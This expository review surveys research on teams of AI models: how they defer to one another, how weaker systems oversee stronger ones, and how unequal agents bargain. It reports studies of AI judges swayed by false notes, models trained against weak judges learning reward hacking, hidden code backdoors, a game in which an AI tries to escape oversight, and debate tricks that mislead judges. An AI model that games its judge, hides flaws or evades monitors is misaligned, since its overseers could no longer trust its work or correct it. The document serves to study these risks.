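| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's conclusion gives the teams' shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". But those figures come from comparing the last column of the table with teams that were not told. For Humanity's Last Exam, the calculation is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5 = 41.1%. The same calculation for teams that were told gives shortfalls of 3.7% to 24.2%.

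The last column is also a very high standard, because it counts a question as solved if any of the four models got it right, even by luck. On a question with four options, at least one of four models guessing independently would be right 68% of the time.

The teams look better when compared with their strongest member. When no expert was named, they scored within two points of that member on four of the five benchmarks, and with only 100 questions per benchmark, gaps that small could be chance. When an expert was named, they beat their strongest member on four of the five. However, the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, and always picked a model with the right answer if there was one. On SimpleQA, they also told the models that the expert's answer was known to be correct. A hospital using such a team would not have that information before choosing a treatment.

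Even so, the teams did not use all of this help. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 36%, but it would have scored 47.5% by copying the named expert every time.

Teams also scored higher with discussion than with voting alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%. The team scored 14% when it voted without discussion, because the weaker models could outvote GPT-5. It scored 28% after discussion, so the weaker models deferred to GPT-5 on many questions without being told to.

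The only large shortfall without a named expert was on MATH-500, where the team scored 10.5 points below its best member. That team was GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all released in 2024 or earlier. The survival and election tasks used two of these models. The worst results therefore all come from old, small models, and newer ones might do better on the ranking tasks too. But the type of task probably also matters, since a team can settle on a rank halfway between two proposals but not on an answer halfway between options A and B.

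### Averaging

To find out why the teams fell short, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label what members did in 30 conversations for each ranking task. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument and then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Teams whose members made more proposals of this kind fell further short of their expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the election task. Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions, and better when the others adopted the expert's view. The yacht task showed the same tendencies, but too weakly to rule out chance.

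These are only correlations, and a difficult discussion could produce both more compromise and a worse ranking. An experiment with the instructions provides stronger evidence. An automatic search for better wording produced a prompt that told members to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless they had an extremely good reason not to. This cut the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's own error of 13.6. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the problem is the team's deliberation and not the phrasing of the prompt. But the result also shows that models defer much more if the instruction is blunt enough, although a team that is going to copy its expert has little reason to hold a discussion.

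Worsnip describes a strong view in the philosophical dispute about experts, that laypeople should replace their own judgment with the expert's. These models instead treated the expert's ranking as one more opinion to combine with their own, which made the result worse on these tasks.

Averaging also explains why larger teams do worse. Suppose the expert recommends a 7-day course of antibiotics and everyone else recommends 14 days. If all opinions count equally, a team of two settles on 10.5 days, a team of four on 12.25 and a team of eight on about 13.1. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on the three ranking tasks and found that the shortfall grew with team size on all three, whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

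The same arithmetic limits the harm that one bad member can do. In another test, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the team's results hardly changed. Similarly, if seven members of a team recommended 14 days of antibiotics and an eighth recommended 30, the average would rise only to 16. The researchers ran each version just three times. The saboteur also had no special status, and a bad adviser that the others regard as an authority can do much more damage.

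### What models defer to

Several experiments have tested what makes a model give up its own answer. In most, the researchers wrote the other members' answers themselves so they could change one feature at a time.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a test built from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions in which a model answers after six other agents. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. When the six agents gave the same wrong answer, the largest model in each of five families missed between 10% and 40% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The average was 23.5%.

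If the six agents had been right in earlier rounds, the average rose to 31.3%, so the models did give some weight to a good record. When the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, the models got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The models seem to have gone against unreliable agents instead of sensibly ignoring them, even when the agents gave the answer the models would have given alone.

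**Group labels.** In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The researchers changed only the description of the participants. They then counted how often a model dropped its own answer for the wrong one:

| Who agreed on the wrong answer | How often the model followed |
|---|---|
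| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Models from its own family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, when it belongs to another family | 6.9% |
| Members of its own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |
| Participants labelled as safety-aligned | 19.6% |
| Participants labelled as not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The colour groups were called blue and green and meant nothing at all, yet a model was about four times as likely to follow its own colour as the other one. (Two of the differences from the unlabelled group, for human participants and for models of the same family, could be chance.)

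The label also changed how the model responded to a correct answer from another participant. When a majority from the model's own group was wrong and a member of the other group corrected it, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% when nobody objected. A correction from inside the group made no difference. This would be a serious problem for a mixed team. If three of the hospital's four models came from one company and the strongest came from another, the strongest model's corrections could push the other three further towards their shared mistake.

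Letting the models reason before answering removed most of these effects. It halved the rate at which they followed an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and an outsider's correction no longer backfired. But Soffer and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority. More reasoning may therefore make a team lose some useful deference as well as harmful deference.

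In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them what one to nine friends, experts or other language models had answered. The stated answer was right half the time. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were labelled as experts and 16.0% if they were labelled as other language models. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

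Because each question has only two possible answers, these figures include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Without advice, the four models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Advice from nine language models therefore raised the error rate by only about 5 percentage points, and advice from nine experts raised it by about 25.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did on reading questions, they moved towards a human expert's answer 91% of the time and towards a friend's 40% of the time.

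**Seniority.** In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents plan a patient's treatment in sequence. The first adds risk scores and the second works out the correct plan from clinical guidelines. The third plays a senior clinician who distrusts paperwork and proposes a wrong plan. The fourth checks for allergies, forbidden drugs and dosing errors, and the fifth writes the final plan.

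In ten runs without any comment on the third agent's standing, the final plan was right every time. In ten other runs, the last two agents were told in their instructions that the third was highly experienced, but also that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was wrong every time.

The contrast is striking, but the runs within each condition were nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests would. The fourth agent was also instructed not to add its own clinical reasoning, so it could hardly have challenged the clinician on the main point, regardless of how it viewed the clinician's reputation.

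*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied opinions on matters with no right answer, such as whether a neighbourhood should phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each group of 20 agents, the instructions gave 16 a private opinion against the proposal. The instructions also told these opponents that others seemed to be in favour and that they should try to fit in. Between 64% and 94% of them, depending on the model, made neutral or supportive statements in the public discussion. Without those two lines in the instructions, the range was still 52% to 92%.

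The authority behind a proposal made little difference to conformity, which was 88% when a few people had casually mentioned the idea and between 80% and 88% at every other level of authority, up to an order from the top. The models' general capability did not predict conformity either, although a comparison of eight models could easily miss a moderate effect.

Open dissent rarely spread. When one agent said it had serious concerns and asked whether it was alone, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of discussions for seven of the models. For GPT-4o, it did so in 48%. One reason may be that the agents misjudged one another's views. After the discussion, agents running on Kimi-K2.7 guessed on average that 42% of their group privately opposed the proposal, but 80% did. A panel of medical models could go wrong in the same way if most of them doubted a dose and each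 took the others' silence for agreement.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Soffer and colleagues found that models follow AI systems more than people, while Bajaj and Tiganj state in their subtitle that human experts matter more than other language models. Both can be true because the people in Soffer's experiment were ordinary participants, and in Bajaj and Tiganj's study ordinary friends had no more influence than language models. The word "expert" swayed the models. Soffer's prompts also told the tested model that it was an AI and that some of the others were "like you", which invited it to side with them.

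One remark about seniority decided every case in the clinical pipeline, but naming the expert had almost no effect in the survival tasks. The likeliest explanation is that the models in the survival tasks had already written down their own rankings and could compromise between those and the expert's. The last two agents in the pipeline had no earlier answer to defend and had to choose one plan or the other. If this explanation is right, a hospital that wants its models to defer should show them the expert's opinion before they answer, and one that wants them to catch the expert's mistakes should have them answer first.

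The opinion study compared weak authority with strong authority, while the clinical pipeline compared an authority with none. In the opinion study, the group also put pressure on opponents at every level of authority. Conformity was already above 80%, so a stronger endorsement could not increase it much.

Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent. When six agents were wrong, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 lost 95% of its right answers, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 29%. The opinion study (YS) found no such pattern, but it compared models from six companies on assigned opinions, where knowing more doesn't help. Weng and colleagues compared sizes within a family, on questions where a better model is more likely to know the answer.

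A model's uncertainty probably explains much of the remaining variation. Guo, Yan and colleagues (*It's Not Always Sycophancy*, 2026) asked a model each question 50 or 100 times to see how firmly it held its answer. A user then suggested a different answer, which was always wrong. On economics questions, seven models switched an average of 10% of the time when they had given the same answer in every trial, and 38% when their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4, the newest of them, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. The difference was smaller on medical diagnoses, where GPT-5.4 switched 16.6% of the time when certain and 18.1% when uncertain.

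The pressure in this study came from a user, and models may react differently to pressure from other models. If they react the same way, the same models will conform more in an experiment with hard questions than in one with easy questions. A team's strongest member would also give way most often on the questions it finds hardest. Those may be the questions where the team has the most to gain from that member's knowledge, because the weaker members are even less likely to know the answer.

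Few of these cues are good evidence of which model is best at the task. The exceptions are a past record and an expert label that someone has checked. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each model's judgment before it sees the others', weighing contributions by evidence from the task, and verifying identities from outside. Collecting judgments first is not enough by itself, since Pappu's teams did that and then averaged them.

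### Teams with a leader

A leader can use the strongest member's answer without waiting for the rest to agree. A leader that always took the answer of the model with the best overall record would have matched that model's score and beaten the leaderless teams without a named expert on all five benchmarks, though usually by two points or less. Such a leader needs only a record of how the members have done, not knowledge of science or mathematics. It would also save the cost of running the other three models.

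To beat the strongest member, the leader has to recognise when a weaker member is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a leader that always did this would have raised the score from 29% to 47.5%. But part of that gain comes from lucky guesses, which no leader could identify.

A leader that hears from every member before deciding is open to the same pressures as the other members. Huang and colleagues had a leader hear from ten agents about a false news story, summarise the evidence and decide whether the story was true. Seven agents relied on popular outlets that were spreading the story, and three had checked it against specialist sources. In six of ten runs, the leader concluded that the story was true.

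In a second experiment, a moderator had to choose a remedy for an overheating phone. Engineers had found a software fault and wanted to patch it, which was the right answer. Analysts who had read thousands of customer reviews wanted to slow the processor down. When the moderator initially favoured the patch but seven of the ten agents were analysts, it switched to slowing the processor by the last round in every run. When it initially favoured slowing the processor and seven of the ten were engineers, it switched to the patch in 75% of runs.

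The moderator did more than follow the majority. When its first opinion and the majority were both right, it supported the right remedy in 97.5% of its statements. When both were wrong, it supported the wrong one in only 66.6%, so the engineers' evidence seems to have had some effect even then. But there were only four runs of each version, and the moderator had no record of who had been right before, which is the information that would help a leader most.

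### Should the stronger model direct or carry out?

An orchestrator decides how to divide the work as well as which answer to use. If the hospital has one strong model and several weak ones, it can make the strong model the orchestrator or have a weak model direct the strong one.

Suppose a review of a patient's medication needs a good plan, followed by several parts that all have to be right, such as reading the record and calculating each dose. The strong model produces a good plan 90% of the time and gets each part right 90% of the time. The weak model does so 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. With n parts, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ if the strong model plans and the weak one carries out the parts, and 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ if they swap roles.

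| Arrangement | Two parts | Eight parts | Eight parts, failed parts redone once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model directs weak ones | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Weak model directs the strong one | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Strong model does everything | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

When a task has few parts, the plan matters most and the strong model should direct. With four or more parts, small differences in execution add up, and in this example the strong model should do the work instead. If the orchestrator can tell when a part has failed and have it redone, one retry raises the weak model's success rate on each part from 80% to 96%, and the quality of the plan becomes the main difference again. A strong director with weak subagents therefore suits work that is easy to check, such as code with good tests.

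In the example, the strong model does best by doing everything itself, so the work would have to be divided for other reasons, such as cost, speed or access to data. The example also assumes that a bad plan always makes the task fail. In practice, a strong subagent might notice that its instructions make no sense, and if it is free to object, a weak director would do less harm.

Two systems from the previous section suggest how the example might work out in practice. *LEASH* still handed most tasks to the stronger model that had planned them, so a good plan did not make up for weak execution there. In ARIA's tests, the orchestrator seldom consulted the stronger model when it had the choice, so an orchestrator can have a strong model available and make poor use of it.

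A weak director is good enough when planning takes little skill or when someone else has already done it. If the hospital has a standard protocol for reviewing medication, the on-site model can follow it about as well as the hosted model could, and the hosted model should do the difficult parts. The on-site model may even be the better director if the plan depends on information only it has. If the patient's kidney function fell overnight, the most important step is to recalculate every dose that depends on kidney function, and a hosted model that never received the test result has no reason to include that step.

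## Can a weaker system check the work of a stronger one?

A weaker system can check a stronger one's work when checking takes less skill than doing the work. Formal proofs and software with good tests suit a weak checker because a short program can check either one without being able to write it. Long plans and open-ended advice are much harder to check because the checker may have to redo most of the work to judge them.

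Suppose the hospital's hosted model schedules 30 infusions on eight pumps for the night. Each infusion has to start within a certain time, and some drugs must not run through the same line. Finding a schedule that works may take a long search, but checking one only requires going through 30 start times and at most 435 pairs of drugs. The on-site model can do that, and so can an ordinary program. But the check covers only the written rules. If they don't mention that a certain drug needs a nurse at the bedside, a bad schedule can pass.

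Suppose the hosted model writes a six-month treatment plan for a patient with heart failure, weak kidneys and depression. The on-site model can still catch an overdose or an allergy. But it can't use a list of rules to determine whether the plan as a whole is good, and the outcome may not show this either, since a patient who gets worse might have done so under any plan. To judge the plan, the on-site model would need about as much medical skill as the hosted model needed to write it.

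### Measuring the effect of the gap

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people or weaker systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how an overseer's chances of success change as the capability gap grows. In the study, language models played four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to vote out one secret enemy. In Debate, a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

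The results use the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the ratings. With a gap of 400 points, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the stronger player, so the weaker player wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers also used the win rates to give each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then worked out how many points a model's game rating rises for each point of general rating. This slope can differ between the two roles, and it can drop to zero when a model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly.

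How much a general gap of 400 points changes the odds in the game depends on the slopes. Suppose an overseer and its opponent start out even, and the opponent then gains 400 general points. If the opponent's slope is 1, the odds become 10 to 1 in its favor. If its slope is 0.5, it gains only 200 game points, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If its slope is 2, it gains 800 game points, and the overseer wins 1% of the time.

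| Game | Stronger overseers | Stronger opponents | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | do better | do about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | do better | do better, but gain less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | do slightly better | do much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | do better | do about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other three games. Wargames has the lowest figure despite its favourable slopes, so the opponents must start far ahead. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models produced a working flaw more often, but their hidden flaws were no harder to spot.

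These percentages are also extrapolations, because the general ratings of the 14 models ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The percentages also assume that the overseer can divide the gap into the best number of smaller steps.

### Nested oversight

If the on-site model is too weak to check the hosted model, the hospital could put other models in between. The on-site model would check a slightly stronger model, which would check a stronger one, and so on until the last of them checked the hosted model. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but every check has to succeed.

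Suppose the hosted model is 800 general points above the on-site model, and each general point is worth one game point in both roles. Suppose also that the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent with the same general rating. With a single check, the on-site model is 800 − 400 = 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split evenly across four checks, each overseer is 200 general points below the model it checks, which puts it 400 − 200 = 200 points ahead in the game, and it succeeds 76% of the time. All four checks succeed with probability 0.76⁴, or about 33%.

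| Number of checks | General gap at each | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

No simple formula gives the best number of checks, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success for every number from 1 to 20 and choose the number with the highest chance. They also prove results for some special cases in which both slopes are 1. When the task very strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches one check for every 174 points of the general gap. When the task favours neither side, a single check is best. In that case, with a gap of 400 points, one check would succeed 9% of the time and two in a row only 6%.

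Even the best arrangement in the table fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear power, where the American standard is a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per year. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that a model that passes one is fit to carry out the next. In practice, one check could affect another, so the overall success rate could be higher or lower than the product of the individual rates.

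### Overseers who expect the answer to be right

An Elo rating treats an overseer's skill as fixed, but how well an overseer checks answers also depends on its prior beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this in people, asking 192 participants difficult questions outside their expertise and letting them discuss each one with GPT-4. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it answered 75% of the questions correctly). Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

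Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That is a sensible way to delegate, but it involves no checking, and it helps less as models learn more of what people know.

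An overseer can be misled even when it can inspect the evidence itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and open files to check whether an agent had finished its task. The researchers then added a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it, depending on the judge and the type of task.

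In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then marked the job as failed anyway. In most of their reversals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 likewise stated the right conclusion and then went along with the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence. The Claude judges reversed themselves more often when they investigated longer, though the longer runs may also have involved harder cases.

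A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut Sonnet's rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the review note always contradicted Sonnet's verdict, so it was right whenever Sonnet was wrong, and the warning also cut the rate at which Sonnet corrected its own mistakes from 30% to 12%. Suppose a judge with these rates gets 80 verdicts out of 100 right, and a note contradicts each one. Without the warning, the judge would reverse about 14 right verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones. With it, the judge would reverse about 4 and correct about 2. The warning helps in this example, but the judge would do better if it never saw the notes.

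### Shared mistakes

A checker can also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. To measure this, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance: (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

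Researchers had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without giving them an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

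A judge that marks from its own knowledge will naturally accept an error it shares, so the effect need not be favouritism. It is a problem for oversight either way, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. The judges were models from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

### Help from a critic

A weak judge may do better if a second strong model points out flaws in the first one's work. This is the idea behind debate, and some recent results are much better than the near-chance figure from Engels and colleagues' game. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a strong model solve a programming problem or a grid puzzle and another copy agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

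They compared this with a version in which the judge heard only the first copy defend its work. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised it by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5%. The score also rose for a pair of Qwen models, but not for two other pairs.

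In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing from a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a hospital could test for both conditions before paying for a critic. It could probably also skip the rebuttals, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

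In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from only one side did not help. Among AI judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. The title's contrast between people and AI models may partly reflect their different starting accuracy, since a judge that is already right 85% of the time has less to gain.

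Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the same tricks would probably have less effect in a typical debate. But a model trained to win debates would learn to use the tricks that sway judges.

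Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a strong model is trained with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to influence the judge instead of solving the problems. When they added a critic that gained whatever reward the first model lost, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

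The critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing at length. The judge's task was also harder than looking for errors, because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that finds the bad step may have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the advantage of checking over solving.

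### Limiting the harm from missed mistakes

Overseers will miss some mistakes, so another approach is to limit how often these do harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the strong system always has a safe fallback option. Several weaker overseers score every option, and each option receives a penalty, Δ, that adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system takes the option with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how good the option is and λ sets how cautious it must be.

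After each decision, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless decisions to cancel out a harmful one. If harm occurs more often than 1 time in 20, λ keeps rising until the system always chooses the fallback. In the long run, the rate of harm cannot exceed the target, even if the overseers are poor judges, provided that they never give another option exactly the same score as the fallback.

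Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and about half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The overseers were ten separate runs of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the fallback was the lowest-effort solution.

| Rule | Flawed solutions accepted | Tasks solved |
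|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers' judgment seems to have contributed little. If the system had ignored the overseers and used the most thorough solution on a random 9% of tasks and the fallback on the rest, it would also have accepted 5.0% flawed solutions on average. It would have solved about 13.5% of tasks instead of 14.3%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 300. The random rule would require knowing in advance how common the flaws were, however, while λ adjusts to this automatically. The overseers seem to have helped more in a text adventure game, where the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the score.

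The guarantee also depends on finding out which decisions did harm. The hospital would usually know by morning for the infusion schedule, but might never know for the six-month plan. If news could arrive up to 30 decisions late, the guaranteed limit after 1,000 decisions would be about 3 percentage points higher. The six-month plan might also have no harmless fallback, since leaving heart failure untreated is dangerous. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes.

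### When nobody knows the answer

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise count the overseer's mistakes. Failures on such tasks are worrying for oversight in general, because a judge that abandons a verdict after confirming it row by row is unlikely to keep one on a matter of clinical opinion. Brown and colleagues found fewer reversals on programming tasks with tests the judge could run than on some tasks that were harder to verify, though they did not measure how verifiable each task was.

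Success in these experiments is limited evidence that real oversight would work. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one when no objective answer exists. In Engels and colleagues' games, the opponents tried to defeat the overseer because they were instructed to, and a system with its own reasons for doing so might behave differently. Many debate experiments also make the strong model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with it scores only 50%. If a deployed model is right 95% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it scores 95%, which is much harder to beat.

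To get some known answers, the hospital could mix old plans in which physicians later found a serious mistake into the plans that the on-site model reviews, and count how many of the mistakes it catches. But this test would include only mistakes that physicians eventually noticed, so it would leave out any kind that the hosted model makes and physicians also miss. The hospital could also split the six-month plan into parts that are easier to check, such as the first doses and the dates of blood tests, and leave the overall judgment to a physician.

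## What happens when unequal systems bargain against each other?

When agents of unequal capability bargain, the stronger one usually gets a better price for the person or company it represents. In the main experiments so far, the gap is roughly 1% to 14% of the price. But the model's developer and the user's instructions can each matter as much as the model's capability.

The hospital's model and the provider's, which have so far mostly worked on the same patients, now negotiate what the provider charges. If the hospital would pay up to $10 for a consultation that costs the provider $4, a sale creates a *surplus* of $6, and the price determines who gets it. At $8, the provider gets $4 of the surplus and the hospital gets $2. Each side also has an *outside option*, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. If a second provider offers the same service for $7, the hospital has no reason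 to pay the first one more than that, so only $3 is left to divide.

### How a stronger agent can gain

A stronger agent might estimate the other side's limit more accurately. If the provider's agent works out that the hospital has no other offer and would pay up to $10, it can hold out for $9.50. It might also make better offers, for example by opening high, conceding slowly, or cutting the price in return for something the hospital hardly values. And it might make fewer mistakes, such as agreeing to a price below the provider's costs.

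An agent can get a better deal if it knows the other side's limit. When Huang and colleagues had a supplier agent and a purchaser agent negotiate for up to ten rounds, a supplier that knew the purchaser's upper limit used it as an anchor and took more of the surplus. But the researchers gave the supplier this limit, and a model that has to infer it may not use it well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often inferred the other side's preferences early and accurately, but their offers depended more on the opening bids and a tendency to accommodate the other side than on those preferences.

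*TERMS-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Among 13 models, the best (Claude Opus 4.6) obtained 3.7 times as much of the available surplus as the worst (GPT-4o-mini), which also lost to a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. Grok 4.20 estimated its opponent's type most accurately but finished in the middle. Smaller models had trouble using the opponent's type even when the researchers revealed it. Better estimates therefore don't seem to explain much of the current gap between models.

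### An office marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and posted listings and haggled without consulting anyone.

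Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The mixed markets allowed Anthropic to estimate how much difference the model made:

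| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models did equally well. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first three of the five differences are statistically reliable. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user 12% to 13% of that per item. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

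The price estimates may be a little high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities. Opus's extra deals are also hard to interpret, since a Haiku agent might otherwise have made some of them.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. But a test with 28 people would detect a true two-to-one preference for the Opus results only about 38% of the time. People may also not care about a couple of dollars on a $20 item.

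Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

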